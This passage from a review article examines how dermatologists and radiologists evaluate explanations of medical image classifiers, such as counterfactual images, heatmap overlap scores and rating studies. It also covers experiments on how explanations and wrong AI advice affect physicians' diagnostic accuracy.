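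For every classifier, the dermatologists most often noted darker pigment in the lesion as the difference between images. The darker version was usually the one the classifier judged malignant, which is consistent with how dermatologists read moles. The exception was ModelDerm on dermoscopic images, a type it was not trained on, where darker pigment made a benign prediction more likely.

Other differences had little to do with the lesion. More prominent grooves in the surrounding skin shifted Scanoma's and ModelDerm's predictions towards benign, and hair usually did the same in dermoscopic images. A pinker image shifted some classifiers towards benign and others towards malignant. In ordinary photographs, the malignant version consistently had darker skin around the lesion, most markedly for SIIM-ISIC, which had been trained only on light skin. DeGrave and colleagues could not tell whether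 that classifier responded to skin tone or to poor lighting, because the generator did not separate the two, but either would be a problem for patients with dark skin.

They checked the effect of the pink tint directly by shifting the colour of all 20,260 dermoscopic images in their collection by computer, without the generator, and running the classifiers again. DeepDerm scored pinker images as more benign and Scanoma scored them as more malignant, as the dermatologists' descriptions had suggested. This is the best evidence in the audit that the method finds real dependencies, but it covers only one attribute because nobody can yet add hair or skin grooves to a photograph so cleanly. The check also measured changes in score rather than missed melanomas.

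The dermatologists also judged which image looked more like melanoma. Their answers agreed most often with Scanoma's, even though other classifiers in the group were more accurate. A classifier can therefore match specialists' judgments of what looks like melanoma and still be worse at detecting it than other classifiers.

How often the dermatologists mentioned an attribute is only a rough guide to its importance, because they may miss a subtle change that greatly affects the score but note a conspicuous one every time. DeGrave and colleagues also warn that a classifier may use patterns that people have no words for. The generator may also change several features together, as the knobs did in the audit by Rahman and colleagues.

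### Other generators and a mixed panel

In *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets*, Lang, Yaya-Stupp and colleagues at Google (2023) tried to separate the features before showing them to reviewers. They trained an image generator with many internal settings, each of which tends to control one visual attribute. A program moved every setting up and down and ranked the attributes by how often this changed the classifier's output by more than 0.15. The reviewers then saw the top attributes one at a time, each weakened and strengthened on several images.

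The reviewers were machine learning engineers, social scientists and a clinical specialist for each type of image, such as a cardiothoracic radiologist for chest X-rays. Across eight tasks they recognised many textbook signs, such as an enlarged heart on abnormal chest X-rays. They also found that underexposure made the classifier more likely to label an X-ray "abnormal", and that eye makeup in photographs of the eye made another classifier more likely to predict low haemoglobin. An ophthalmologist can recognise makeup, but knowledge of eye disease does not explain its link with haemoglobin. Presumably women are more likely both to wear makeup and to have low haemoglobin.

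Lang and colleagues say that technical or clinical experts alone would probably not have identified some of these associations. The Frankfurt project is consistent with the clinical part of that claim, since six researchers looked at the shoulders without wondering about them. Neither project had a single-profession panel for comparison. Lang and colleagues also treat their panel's conclusions as hypotheses for later studies, not as proof of cause.

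In *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations*, Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues (2026) object to any use of generators, because a generator explains one black box with another. If a generator's altered image of a mole shows less hair, the classifier may be responding to hair, or the generator may have learned that benign moles in its training data are less hairy. The researchers' method, which uses no generator, finds the diseased image most similar to a healthy one, takes the pixel values that were enough for the classifier to call that image diseased, and shifts a small patch of the healthy image towards those values until the classifier's answer changes.

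The result need not look like a real disease, and Kelly and colleagues argue that an audit shouldn't require it to. If a meaningless smudge changes the classification from "healthy" to "tumour", the developer needs to know. This seems right for a developer working alone, but it suits a specialist review less well, because specialists would struggle to describe a smudge in medical terms. The dermatologists could write "skin lines more prominent" only because the generator had produced realistic skin.

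### Radiologists as checkers of the test images

For RoentMod, the X-ray editor by Cooke and colleagues, radiologists made sure that the edited X-rays were fit for use as tests, but they did not review any classifier's explanation.

To choose the editing strength, Cooke and colleagues edited five normal films with 100 combinations of two settings, and a board-certified radiologist picked the combinations that gave the most realistic films with the requested finding. Readers then checked 800 edited films and judged 93% of them realistic. After this check, the researchers dropped emphysema and small nodules. For each of the six remaining findings, the readers had seen the requested finding in 89% to 99% of the films. The researchers used the readers' notes on unrequested findings, such as enlarged hearts, as the standard for judging how much a classifier's other scores should rise.

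All four classifiers in the study responded to findings that should not have affected their scores. The large model Ark+ responded least, except to lung masses. In ElixrB, another large general-purpose model, adding a single finding could raise the scores for pneumonia or fluid in the lungs by 58 to 75 percentile points.

The editing may explain some of these results. Cooke and colleagues compared a real film with an edited one, so any faint trace of the editing appears in only one of them. They acknowledge that edited films may contain changes invisible to a reader. Both large models tended to report fluid in the lungs whatever the added finding was, which could be a shortcut or a reaction to such a trace. This is less of a problem for DeGrave and colleagues' pairs, because both images come from the generator. The reader study also included no real films, so nobody knows how many real films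 the radiologists would have called artificial.

The edited films were also useful for repair. Cooke and colleagues trained a new classifier on 65,315 real films and 136,000 synthetic ones, using the readers' notes to label unintended findings the editor might have added. Compared with a classifier trained only on real films from the same hospital, its AUROC was 3% to 19% higher on two collections. On data from elsewhere, it improved for five of six findings, by 1% to 11%. The new classifier also overcorrected somewhat, since each synthetic film had been given only one finding and the classifier tended to underrate a second finding when one was already present.

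Newer tools need still less from radiologists. *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models* (Xing, Rasal and colleagues, 2026) presents a generator that can change a patient's apparent age or sex, the direction of the X-ray beam or the fluid around a lung. Other classifiers, rather than radiologists, check that only the intended attribute changed. Xing and colleagues report that the images can reveal a shortcut in a classifier and help to remove it. If the Frankfurt team had thought to test age, they could have used a tool like this to make a child's film look like an adult's and see whether the Covid-19 score changed.

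### Missed faults and quicker methods

These case studies all describe reviews that found something. A team that sees nothing odd in its heatmaps is unlikely to publish a paper about it, whether the classifier was sound or the reviewers missed a fault, so published successes can't be used to estimate how often reviews find faults. Even a successful review leaves the number of remaining faults unknown. Estimating how often reviewers miss a fault requires planted faults, like the hospital tags on the hand X-rays.

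The Frankfurt project at least shows how each problem was found. Heatmaps revealed the letter R and the age difference. The possible overlap of patients between training and test films was suspected because the collection had no patient data, and an ordinary test on new images revealed the trouble with the Hannover films. A team that relied on heatmaps alone would have missed the last two problems.

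A heatmap may not have been needed to find the age difference. The children's films came from a source called the "Pediatric Bacterial and Viral Pneumonia Data Set", so anyone who traced the origin of each class would have seen from the title that these films were of children. According to Pfeuffer et al., Oh and colleagues had recognised the problem in 2020 and chosen their data accordingly, and Garcia Santa Cruz and colleagues criticised the blind use of such collections in 2021. Many other groups used the films without noticing. People needed a reason to check the source, and the physicians' question about shoulders gave them one.

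The usual alternative is to test the classifier at another hospital, but whether this reveals a fault depends on the films chosen. The Hannover set contained only Covid-19 cases. If those patients were mostly adults, the faulty classifier from loop 2 could have scored well, because it would have labelled nearly every adult as a Covid-19 case. A few dozen films of healthy adults would have revealed the fault.

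The skin audit also began with ordinary testing. Before anyone looked at a counterfactual image, DeGrave and colleagues tested all five classifiers on 282 biopsy-proven images that none of the classifiers had trained on, and none performed satisfactorily. These results were enough to warn users but, unlike a finding such as "the colour balance affects the score", gave developers no idea what to fix. Once someone has identified a possible cause, testing it may not require a specialist. Rahman and colleagues cite a study of a certified melanoma classifier in which surgical ink on the skin raised the classifier's scores and reduced the share of harmless lesions it correctly cleared from 84.1% to 45.8%.

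In these cases, the specialists contributed mostly by suggesting what might be causing the fault. It is not yet known whether they do so sooner or more often than an engineer with the source list and a good test set. None of these projects included a fair comparison, in which two groups would examine the same classifiers with planted faults, only one group would see explanations, and researchers would record what each group found and how long it took.

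## Studies in which specialists rate explanations

Rating studies measure what specialists think of a set of explanations, whereas case studies record faults that somebody happened to notice. In one common design, specialists draw the diseased region on each film, and a program measures how well the heatmap matches the drawing. In the other, specialists score the explanation itself or say what is wrong with it. Both designs measure plausibility, so neither can show on its own whether the classifier used the highlighted region.

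### Measuring overlap

Most overlap studies report the average intersection over union (IoU) across many films and the hit rate, which is the share of cases in which the brightest point of the heatmap falls inside the region the specialist marked. The hit rate does not depend on the size or shape of the rest of the heatmap.

Suppose that a film 35 centimetres wide shows a round nodule 2 centimetres across, with an area of about 3.1 square centimetres. A heatmap with a 7 by 7 grid lights up exactly the one cell that contains the nodule. That cell covers 25 square centimetres, so

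$$\text{IoU}=\frac{3.1}{25}\approx 0.13,$$

although no other cell would have been a better choice. A radiologist who draws a slightly generous circle, 3 centimetres across, around the same nodule gets 3.1/7.1, or 0.44. The heatmap may do badly on hit rate too. Its brightest point is near the middle of the cell, and a nodule that is equally likely to lie anywhere inside the cell covers the middle only about 35% of the time.

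Qiu (2026) points out in *Rethinking weakly supervised localization on chest radiographs* that a region $\rho$ times as large as the specialist's cannot have an IoU above $1/\rho$. On a large public collection of chest X-rays, Qiu found that the boxes around Grad-CAM's bright regions were typically 2.8 times as large as the radiologist's box. A box of that size could not have an IoU above 0.36, even if it were perfectly centred.

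The size of the bright region also depends on the brightness threshold the researchers choose. When Qiu raised it from 50% to 65% of the map's range, Grad-CAM's boxes shrank to 1.4 times the size of the radiologist's. The share of boxes with an IoU of at least 0.1 barely changed, but the share with an IoU of at least 0.5 fell from 12% to 5%.

### Heatmaps and radiologists on the same films

The best-known overlap study is *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2021; published in a journal in 2022). Two board-certified radiologists outlined ten findings on chest X-rays from Stanford, and their outlines served as the correct answer. Three other radiologists outlined the same findings and marked the most representative point of each, which gave the researchers a human score to compare with the heatmaps' scores. The researchers released part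 of the data as CheXlocalize.

Saporta and colleagues tested seven saliency methods, and Grad-CAM generally did best. Across the ten findings, its average IoU was still 27% lower than the second group's, and its average hit rate was 29% lower. The comparison included only films on which the classifier had correctly detected the finding, so classification errors did not lower the heatmaps' scores. Grad-CAM did worst on findings that were small or had complicated shapes. The classifier detected tubes, wires and other devices very well (AUROC 0.97), but the heatmap's brightest point fell on the device in only 36% of cases.

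Grad-CAM had a higher IoU than the radiologists on two findings, including consolidation, where its score was 56% higher. The difference probably has more to do with the outlines than with Grad-CAM, because consolidation often has no clear edge. The second group's chosen point fell inside the first group's outline in only 51% of consolidation cases, compared with 97% for an enlarged heart.

Saporta and colleagues could not tell whether the classifier, the heatmap or both caused the gap. They call a good classifier with a bad heatmap the "nightmare scenario", because the misleading heatmap might lead a hospital to reject the classifier.

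A later classifier narrows the possibilities a little. Wienholt, Kuhl and colleagues (2025), in *MedicalPatchNet*, cut each film into 64 square patches and had one network score every patch without seeing the others. If $z_i$ is the score of patch $i$ for a finding, the classifier's probability for the whole film is

$$\hat{y}=\sigma\Big(\frac{1}{64}\sum_{i=1}^{64} z_i\Big),$$

where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The heatmap displays the patch scores. Since nothing else enters the sum, the map cannot credit one patch with the influence of another. On the ten CheXlocalize findings, the classifier did about as well as an ordinary network of the same type (AUROC 0.907 and 0.908).

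In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) used the same radiologists' outlines for two more classifiers, a convolutional network and a vision transformer (a network that relates patches of the image to one another).

| Study | Classifier and heatmap | Hit rate | Radiologists' hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wienholt and colleagues | Ordinary network, Grad-CAM | 0.376 | 0.814 |
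| Wienholt and colleagues | MedicalPatchNet, patch scores | 0.485 | 0.814 |
| Chapagai and colleagues | Convolutional network, Grad-CAM | 0.575 | 0.888 |
| Chapagai and colleagues | Vision transformer, Grad-CAM | 0.381 | 0.888 |

The two studies' figures are not directly comparable, because Wienholt and colleagues averaged over ten findings, while Chapagai and colleagues pooled 520 cases of fewer findings. But all four maps fall well short of the radiologists. MedicalPatchNet's result is the most informative, because its misses are unlikely to come from an unfaithful heatmap. In about half the cases, the patch with the strongest evidence apparently lay outside the radiologists' outline, or the patches were too coarse to tell. For an enlarged heart, a miss may also be harmless, because radiologists outline the whole heart and a classifier may need only its edges.

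MedicalPatchNet's lead over Grad-CAM also depends on the measure. Its average IoU was higher when the average included false alarms and missed findings (0.069 against 0.052), but Grad-CAM's was higher on correctly detected findings alone (0.227 against 0.168).

Wienholt and colleagues themselves point out that overlap can also rank explanation methods in the wrong order. If a fracture classifier relied entirely on the letter R in the image, a method that highlighted bones at random would sometimes highlight a fracture, and so would score higher than a method that correctly highlighted the letter.

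### Chance and the choice of outline

A heatmap can also score well because diseases tend to occur in the same places. *Do Saliency Maps Fail Dense Breasts?* (2026), an audit of mammography classifiers, cites earlier work in which a fixed map of typical lesion locations outscored trained classifiers.

Qiu tested whether heatmaps locate findings on individual films by moving the box around each heatmap's bright region, without resizing it, to the centre of the film, to a random place or a certain distance away. If the moved box does just as well, the heatmap has not been shown to locate the finding on that film. On one collection, a box in a fixed position always met a loose standard of success for an enlarged heart. On CheXlocalize, Grad-CAM reliably beat the best of the moved boxes on only two of eight findings by one measure and three of ten by another. The radiologists beat their own moved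 boxes on four to seven of seven or eight findings, so the test can be passed, though it is hard.

The range for the radiologists is so wide partly because the two groups drew outlines of different sizes despite having the same instructions. The second group's outlines were typically only 68% as large as the first group's. When Qiu treated the second group's outlines as correct instead of the first's, the radiologists' result by one measure dropped from seven findings to four.

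Individual readers can differ much more. In *Multimodal Attention-Aware Fusion for Diagnosing Distal Myopathy*, Abbaspour Onari, Magister and colleagues (2025) built a classifier for a group of inherited muscle diseases that show up on MRI. A senior radiologist and seven less experienced ones outlined the diseased areas on the same five images. For one heatmap, 80% of the heat lay inside the senior radiologist's outline. The figure ranged from 2% to 84% for six of the others and was 0% for the seventh. Judged only by the seventh radiologist's outline, the heatmap would appear to have missed the disease completely.

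### Asking specialists what they think

The seven radiologists in the muscle study also commented on the five heatmaps, mostly critically. One complained of "too many areas highlighted outside the region of interest", and another had expected the red area to be more symmetrical. Others called the maps "very broad and generic" or incomplete. A few found individual maps "fairly useful". None agreed that the maps avoided irrelevant or misleading areas. Five said they distrusted the model, and two said they tended to distrust it.

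The radiologists' verdict is harsh for a classifier with 95% accuracy on patients it had not trained on. Abbaspour Onari and colleagues also tested the maps' faithfulness to the model by blurring the most highlighted areas first and, in a second run, the least highlighted first. The average difference in the model's confidence was 0.002 on a scale from −1 to 1, so blurring the areas marked as important mattered hardly more than blurring the rest. The radiologists may well have been right about the maps, but the maps were poor evidence about the model. The accuracy figure isn't enough to establish whether the model deserved trust either, since all the scans came from one dataset.

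Seven people is also a very small sample. If a third of all radiologists would call such maps specific, a randomly chosen panel of seven would include none of those radiologists about 6% of the time.

In *Evaluating Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) techniques in chest radiology imaging*, Ihongbe, Fouad and colleagues (2024) compared Grad-CAM with LIME. LIME divides an image into small patches of similar pixels, hides various combinations of them and fits a simple formula to estimate how much each patch matters. In this study, LIME's display greyed out the less important patches. The researchers showed 26 clinicians, eight of them radiologists, both kinds of explanation for pneumonia on chest X-rays and Covid-19 on CT scans.

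Nineteen participants preferred Grad-CAM and six preferred LIME. Some worried that LIME's grey areas might hide something important. Thirteen said that Grad-CAM's colours made the scans harder to read, and colour blindness was a particular concern. Twenty rated Grad-CAM's usefulness at three or more out of five, which the paper counts as positive, although three is the middle of the scale. Eleven said that the explanations had increased their trust in AI, and 12 were unsure.

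The preference is clear enough to guide display design, but it does not show that Grad-CAM was the more faithful method. Sixteen of the 26 participants had never used an AI imaging tool. Specialists may also find an explanation useful without diagnosing better with it.

Specialists can also describe what they see in a highlighted area, which shows whether they interpret a heatmap the same way. Gandomkar, Khong and colleagues (2022), in *Using Occlusion-Based Saliency Maps to Explain an Artificial Intelligence Tool*, showed 36 radiologists heatmaps for 20 lung CT cases. The researchers made the heatmaps by covering one small block of the scan at a time and recording how much the tool's cancer score changed. The radiologists marked the highlighted areas and described them in the words they would use in a report. They agreed on the main label, such as "nodule" or "vessel", in only 5 of 41 areas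 (12%).

This figure overstates the disagreement because it required all the radiologists who had annotated an area to agree. The average agreement rate was 72% for benign cases that the AI had classified correctly and 50% for cancers that it had missed. Agreement was nearly perfect mainly on normal anatomy, such as blood vessels. The radiologists also saw only one slice of each scan, and it can be hard to tell a vessel from a nodule without the neighbouring slices.

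Gandomkar and colleagues also wanted to know whether the descriptions would expose the AI's errors. For missed cancers, the radiologists still used words that suggest cancer, which is encouraging. But they used words such as "adenocarcinoma" and "spiculated" (having spiky edges) more often for benign nodules that the AI had called malignant than for other benign nodules. These nodules may have looked suspicious, or the radiologists, who knew the AI's decision, may have been influenced by it. Only five cases were misclassified, too few to tell which explanation is right.

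Other studies report ratings that are either much better or similarly poor. In *Explainable transfer learning ensemble AI model for lung ultrasound pneumothorax detection*, five experts judged 84% of the highlighted spots clinically relevant and agreed well with one another (kappa 0.75, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). In *Reporting radiographers' interaction with Artificial Intelligence*, radiographers who interpret X-rays disagreed with the heatmap 46% of the time and agreed perfectly 22% of the time.

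Some of this variation must come from the questions, since "clinically relevant" is an easier standard to meet than perfect agreement. The choice of images also matters. The high rating for *PulmoX-Net* came only from correctly classified films, so it doesn't cover the heatmaps produced when the model is wrong.

In *Anatomy-Grounded Weakly Supervised Prompt Tuning for Chest X-ray Latent Diffusion Models* (2025), two radiologists scored heatmaps from a model that generates X-rays from text. Their scores had correlations of only 0.46 and 0.43 with IoU, which measures how well the heatmap overlaps the marked region. The correlations were somewhat higher, at 0.60 and 0.54, with a measure of how strongly the heat inside the region stands out from the heat outside it. Radiologists may accept a heatmap with an inaccurate outline if it clearly points to the right spot.

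### What different complaints tell a developer

A low average score shows that something is wrong, but the specialists' comments give developers a better idea of where to look. Most comments fall into four types.

The most serious complaint is that a heatmap highlights the wrong area. In *Medical slice transformer for improved diagnosis and explainability on 3D medical images*, a radiologist rated 150 heatmaps from a standard network for 3D scans. Only 37 highlighted a slice that contained the lesion, and none highlighted the lesion's core. The complaint is most useful when the specialist names the highlighted object. MedicalPatchNet and an ordinary network both wrongly labelled one film as pneumothorax, and their heatmaps highlighted a chest tube. Doctors use such tubes to drain a pneumothorax, so a network could easily learn to treat the tube as a sign of one. A developer can check for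 this by testing the network on films that show a tube but no pneumothorax. When the specialist names no object, as in "I disagree with what the AI is highlighting", the developer should first find out whether covering the area changes the output. In the muscle study it hardly did, so the heatmap was more likely at fault.

A heatmap that is too diffuse usually suggests a problem with the explanation method. A radiologist who reviewed heatmaps with Saporta and colleagues found that Grad-CAM often merged several separate lesions into one large area. Saporta and colleagues suspect that this happens because Grad-CAM uses a coarse grid, which was 14 by 14 cells in their study. A developer can therefore try a finer method before changing the classifier. However, the classifier may be relying on a shortcut that affects the whole image, such as the contrast settings of one manufacturer's machines.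 Wienholt and colleagues warn that such a shortcut makes all the image patches in their method look about equally important. If a finer map is just as diffuse, the developer should change the contrast of some films and see whether the classifier's labels change.

If a heatmap leaves out a lesion, the developer needs to know whether the label was right. When there is fluid around both lungs, a classifier may need only one side to give the correct label, and a faithful map may then mark only that side. The omission matters if radiologists use the map to search for disease, but it is not necessarily a fault in the classifier. If the classifier also missed the disease, the specialist's complaint shows which kinds of cases to add to the training data. In *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images*, the few lesions that the heatmaps missed or barely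 marked were typically nodules under 3 millimetres across or faint ones near the edge of the lung. The study reports an average IoU of 0.72, which is surprisingly high for heatmaps. In Saporta and colleagues' study, radiologists reached that level only for an enlarged heart.

Finally, specialists may accept the location a heatmap highlights but want to know why it was highlighted. Participants in Ihongbe and colleagues' survey asked for a comment giving the reason, and 15 of the 26 supported adding text to the heatmaps. The disagreement over the lung CT areas supports their request, since a highlighted spot explains little if one radiologist calls it a vessel and another calls it a nodule. This complaint is about information missing from the display and gives no reason to doubt the classifier. Gandomkar and colleagues suggest labelling the highlighted areas with wording from existing radiology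 reports. The developer would then have to test whether the labels are faithful to the model.

### Plausible heatmaps and wrong labels

A radiologist might hope that an odd heatmap is a sign that a label is wrong. Chapagai and colleagues tested a simple version of this idea on films from Stanford, Hanoi and the hospital where they had trained their classifiers. They measured how strongly the heat was concentrated on the chest. For example, the value is 1.6 if 80% of the heat lies in a chest region that covers half the image. They asked whether this value was higher when the classifier correctly reported a finding than when it wrongly reported one.

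For the convolutional network, the heatmaps were no better than chance at the training hospital (AUROC 0.48) and at Stanford (0.49). In Hanoi they were of some use (0.62), but the classifier's confidence, meaning how far its score was above the threshold for reporting a finding, did better (0.69). There, 57% of the reported findings were wrong. Keeping only the more confident half lowered this to 42%, while keeping the half with the most heat on the chest lowered it to 50%. At the training hospital, selecting by heat slightly raised the error rate.

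An experienced radiologist could probably do better than this measure, which counts heat anywhere in the chest as plausible, even on the wrong lung. But the result gives hospitals no reason to use plausible heatmaps instead of the classifier's confidence when deciding which findings need a second look.

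## Experiments on whether explanations improve diagnosis

An experiment can show whether explanations help doctors diagnose better only if it compares diagnoses made with the machine's label alone to diagnoses made with the label and an explanation. If one group gets a label and a heatmap and the other gets neither, the label alone may account for any difference. Some of the labels also have to be wrong, because an explanation that merely makes doctors trust the machine will look beneficial if the machine is always right.

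### Right and wrong labels with four displays

The experiment by Kayser and colleagues met both conditions. It used four displays: the label alone, or the label with a heatmap, a text explanation or both. The labels were wrong 30% of the time. The participants ranged from medical students to radiology trainees, and all had passed a screening on three chest X-rays. Each X-ray came with some patient context and one suggested finding, such as pneumonia. Participants answered "not present", "maybe present" or "definitely present".

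The same network produced all the labels, and its accuracy was moderate (AUROC 0.75). The researchers told participants that each condition used a different AI model, so that opinions of one display would not carry over to the next. They also doubled the pay of the best-performing 20%.

The three radiologists who scored explanation correctness also decided by majority whether each suggested finding was present. If they thought it was present, they scored how correctly the explanation accounted for it. If they thought it was absent, they scored how correctly the explanation pointed out features on the film that would be relevant to the suggested disease. An explanation for a wrong finding can therefore still score highly, for example by describing a real haze that is not pneumonia.

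Kayser and colleagues divided the explanations into a lower-scoring and a higher-scoring half, which gives four combinations with right and wrong labels. They illustrate each with a case:

| Combination | Label | Explanation | Case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revealing | Wrong | Low score | The network suggests atelectasis. The poor explanations help participants notice the error. |
| Confusing | Right | Low score | The network suggests aspiration (inhaled material in the lungs). Participants do worse with the poor explanations than with the label alone. |
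| Misleading | Wrong | High score | The network suggests alveolar haemorrhage (bleeding into the air sacs). The good explanations lead participants to agree. |
| Convincing | Right | High score | The network suggests pneumonia. Participants do well, especially with text. |

In the constructed case, the CT scan showed that the man with the cough did not have pneumonia, so his case provides two more examples. The heatmap over his shoulder would count as revealing. The sentence about a hazy opacity at the lung base would probably count as misleading, because radiologists who saw only the film would also see the haze and give the sentence a high score.

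Over all 80 films, the four displays led to about the same accuracy, but differences appeared when the researchers separated right labels from wrong ones. With wrong labels, participants who saw only text were 7.3 percentage points less accurate than those who saw text and a heatmap, and 6.2 points less accurate than those who saw only a heatmap. In misleading cases, text made participants 10.1 points more likely to agree with the wrong label than no explanation did. Researchers call accepting a machine's wrong advice "over-reliance".

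The same tendency helped participants in confusing cases, where the label was right but the explanation was poor. They were 6.6 points more accurate with text than with a heatmap in these cases, apparently because a poor sentence was less likely than a poor heatmap to make them reject the label. Overall, they agreed with the AI 67.3% of the time with text and 63.8% with the other displays. Text seems to have made participants more likely to agree with the AI without making them much better at telling right labels from wrong ones.

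Text and a heatmap together worked best in revealing and convincing cases, where the label and the explanation were either both good or both bad. In these cases, the combination raised accuracy to about 84%, which was 6.3 points higher than with no explanation, 7.1 higher than with text alone and 4.5 higher than with a heatmap alone. In confusing and misleading cases, heatmaps lowered accuracy by 4.9 points compared with no explanation. The combination lowered it by 3.9 points, a drop that narrowly missed statistical significance.

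These figures allow a rough estimate of when the combination is worth showing. If a share $s$ of cases is revealing or convincing, the average change in accuracy is

$$6.3s-3.9(1-s),$$

which is positive when $s$ is above 38%. In another passage the paper gives the gain as 4.3 points, which would raise the threshold to 48%. A hospital could estimate its own share by having radiologists score a sample of explanations for patients whose diagnosis is already certain.

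The results are less certain than the individual figures suggest. Kayser and colleagues made many comparisons, and some effects were no longer significant after they corrected for this, though the benefit of the combination in revealing and convincing cases was. The three radiologists agreed only moderately on which findings were present (kappa between 0.45 and 0.50), so some "wrong" labels may have been right. Most importantly for specialist feedback, the researchers deliberately recruited non-specialists, and experienced radiologists may be harder to persuade with a sentence.

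### Boxes drawn on the film

Drew Prinster, Amama Mahmood and colleagues ran an experiment with 220 physicians, 132 of them radiologists. The Radiological Society of North America's *Incorrect AI Advice Influences Diagnostic Decisions* summarises the results, which appeared in 2024. Each physician read eight chest X-rays with advice from an assistant called ChestAId, which was right for six and wrong for two. Half the design used "local" explanations, boxes around the suspicious area. The other half used "global" explanations, which showed a typical film of the suggested disease with a statement that the AI had found the two films similar.

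ChestAId was a fictitious system. Radiologists on the team drew its boxes and chose its example films, so the experiment tests how doctors respond to well-made explanations. It does not test the heatmaps or prototypes that a real network produces, which are often much less precise.

When the advice was correct, physicians were accurate in 92.8% of cases if they saw a box and 85.3% if they saw an example film. With correct advice, 64% of physicians diagnosed a rib fracture when a box marked it, compared with 46% when they saw another patient's fracture. Marking the location may matter because a fracture can be small, and another patient's film doesn't show which rib to look at.

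When the advice was wrong, accuracy was only 23.6% with boxes and 26.1% with example films, a difference that may be due to chance. Most physicians diagnosed the same films correctly when the advice was right, which suggests strong over-reliance on it. But nobody in the experiment read the films without advice, or with advice but no explanation, so the experiment can't show how many errors the wrong advice caused or whether a box is better than no explanation.

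When the advice was right, the effect of expertise depended on the confidence ChestAId reported. Boxes helped radiologists more than example films did only when confidence was low, and helped other physicians more only when it was high. Prinster and colleagues suggest that non-radiologists find a box shown with high confidence especially persuasive, while radiologists are especially sceptical of an example film shown with low confidence. The team also drew tighter boxes and chose more typical examples for high-confidence advice, so the reported confidence may not have been the only cause of these differences.

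Physicians who saw boxes also agreed with the advice faster, whether it was right or wrong. Prinster and colleagues call this "reliance without verification". That may be too harsh, because a doctor can check a marked spot faster than she can compare two whole films. The study's measure combines agreement with speed and can't distinguish a quick check from no check. Still, the boxes didn't noticeably help physicians reject wrong advice.

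In *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2023) gave 223 physicians correct written advice on eight chest X-rays, either with or without a mark showing where the disease was. Prinster and colleagues did not make this comparison. Gaube, Suresh and colleagues also varied whether the advice supposedly came from an AI or from a radiologist.

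The marks raised the accuracy of internal and emergency medicine physicians by 5.66 percentage points. Radiologists improved by 3.41 points, which was not statistically significant. These results are weak evidence for the suggestion in the paper's title that only the first group benefits, because the two gains are fairly similar and the statistical model did not test whether they differed. Radiologists also had less room to improve because they already did very well. On the most difficult film, the mark seemed to help them considerably.

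The advice in the study by Gaube and colleagues was never wrong, so the study could measure only the benefit of trusting it. If physicians accept marked advice more readily, the marks could lower their accuracy when the advice is wrong. The experiment supports using marks to show doctors where a known abnormality is, but not to help them decide whether the machine is right.

### Finding scores, prototypes and reference images

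Gallée, Lisson and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Explainability of Attributes and Prototypes for a Medical Classification Model*, tested explanations that give reasons for a diagnosis, whereas a box only shows where the disease may be. Their model, Proto-Caps, rates how likely a lung nodule on a CT scan is to be malignant, from 1 to 5. It bases the rating on features that radiologists use, such as how round the nodule is and how sharp its margin is. It can also show a stored example image for each feature, so it is both a concept model and a prototype model.

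Six radiologists, four of them with more than nine years' experience, assessed 36 nodules. They saw the model's malignancy rating alone for 12, the rating with feature scores for another 12, and the rating with feature scores and example images for the rest. The researchers chose the nodules so that the model was wrong on half of them, although its normal accuracy is about 93%.

When the model was right, the radiologists did better as they saw more explanation. When it was wrong, they did worst with scores and example images together, while scores alone made little difference. Their confidence in the wrong ratings also tended to rise with the amount of explanation. Still, five of the six said the scores helped them determine malignancy, and three said the same of the example images.

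This is the most direct evidence here that senior specialists can approve of an explanation that misleads them, but the sample is small. Each combination of display and correctness had six nodules, or 36 judgements. If all six radiologists received the same questionnaire, each display was also tested on a different set of nodules, and some sets may have been harder. The radiologists saw a single slice, whereas they normally scroll through the whole scan. Gallée and colleagues note that this may have made them less confident and easier to influence.

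Solomon, Jalilian and colleagues (2024), in *2-Factor Retrieval for Improved Human-AI Decision Making in Radiology*, tested a different kind of example image. When the AI suggests a diagnosis, such as pneumothorax, their display shows four films that physicians have confirmed as cases of it. The doctor can then judge whether her patient's film looks like them. Like pictures in a textbook, the images illustrate the diagnosis but do not show how the network reached its answer.

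In the experiment, 69 physicians, 25 of them radiologists, each diagnosed 12 chest X-rays by choosing from 14 options. They read three X-rays with each of four kinds of help. The labels and saliency maps came from a network published in 2017, and the researchers chose X-rays so that two thirds of the network's labels were correct.

| Help | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong |
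|---|---|---|
| AI label and reference images | 69% | 27% |
| AI label and saliency map | 65% | 25% |
| AI label alone | 64% | 27% |
| No AI | 45% | 24% |

Solomon and colleagues conclude that reference images work best and give their overall accuracy as 70%, but that figure covers only films on which the AI was right. Weighting the table's two columns by two thirds and one third gives 55% for reference images, 52% for saliency maps, 52% for the label alone and 38% without AI. Most of the benefit therefore came from the label. The remaining three points may be due to chance. Each percentage in the table has a margin of error of at least 12 points, and the researchers found no significant difference in how the displays performed with right and wrong labels.

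In the last row, physicians without AI got only 24% of the films right when the AI would have been wrong, so these films were difficult. Wrong advice did not lower average accuracy here because accuracy was already low. In the other rows, too, a low score with wrong advice is evidence of over-reliance only if doctors do better on the same films without the advice.

When radiologists received correct labels, their accuracy was about 65% with reference images, 60% with the label alone and 50% with saliency maps. Solomon and colleagues conclude from this that saliency maps harm experts. However, each figure is based on about 50 answers, from 25 radiologists who each saw about two correctly labelled films, which is too few to support that conclusion.

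### Written reasoning from large language models

The text in the experiment by Kayser and colleagues was a single sentence. Large language models can write a page of argument, which gives a specialist more to check and more to be persuaded by. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, by Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, reports a 2026 experiment that randomly assigned 101 US radiologists to one of four groups. All diagnosed the same 20 patients from a short description and at least one CT or MRI image, and typed in their own answers.

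The first group worked without help. The other three received output from GPT-4, an OpenAI model since surpassed by newer ones. One got a diagnosis with little or no explanation, another got a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with a reason for each, and the last got step-by-step reasoning towards one diagnosis.

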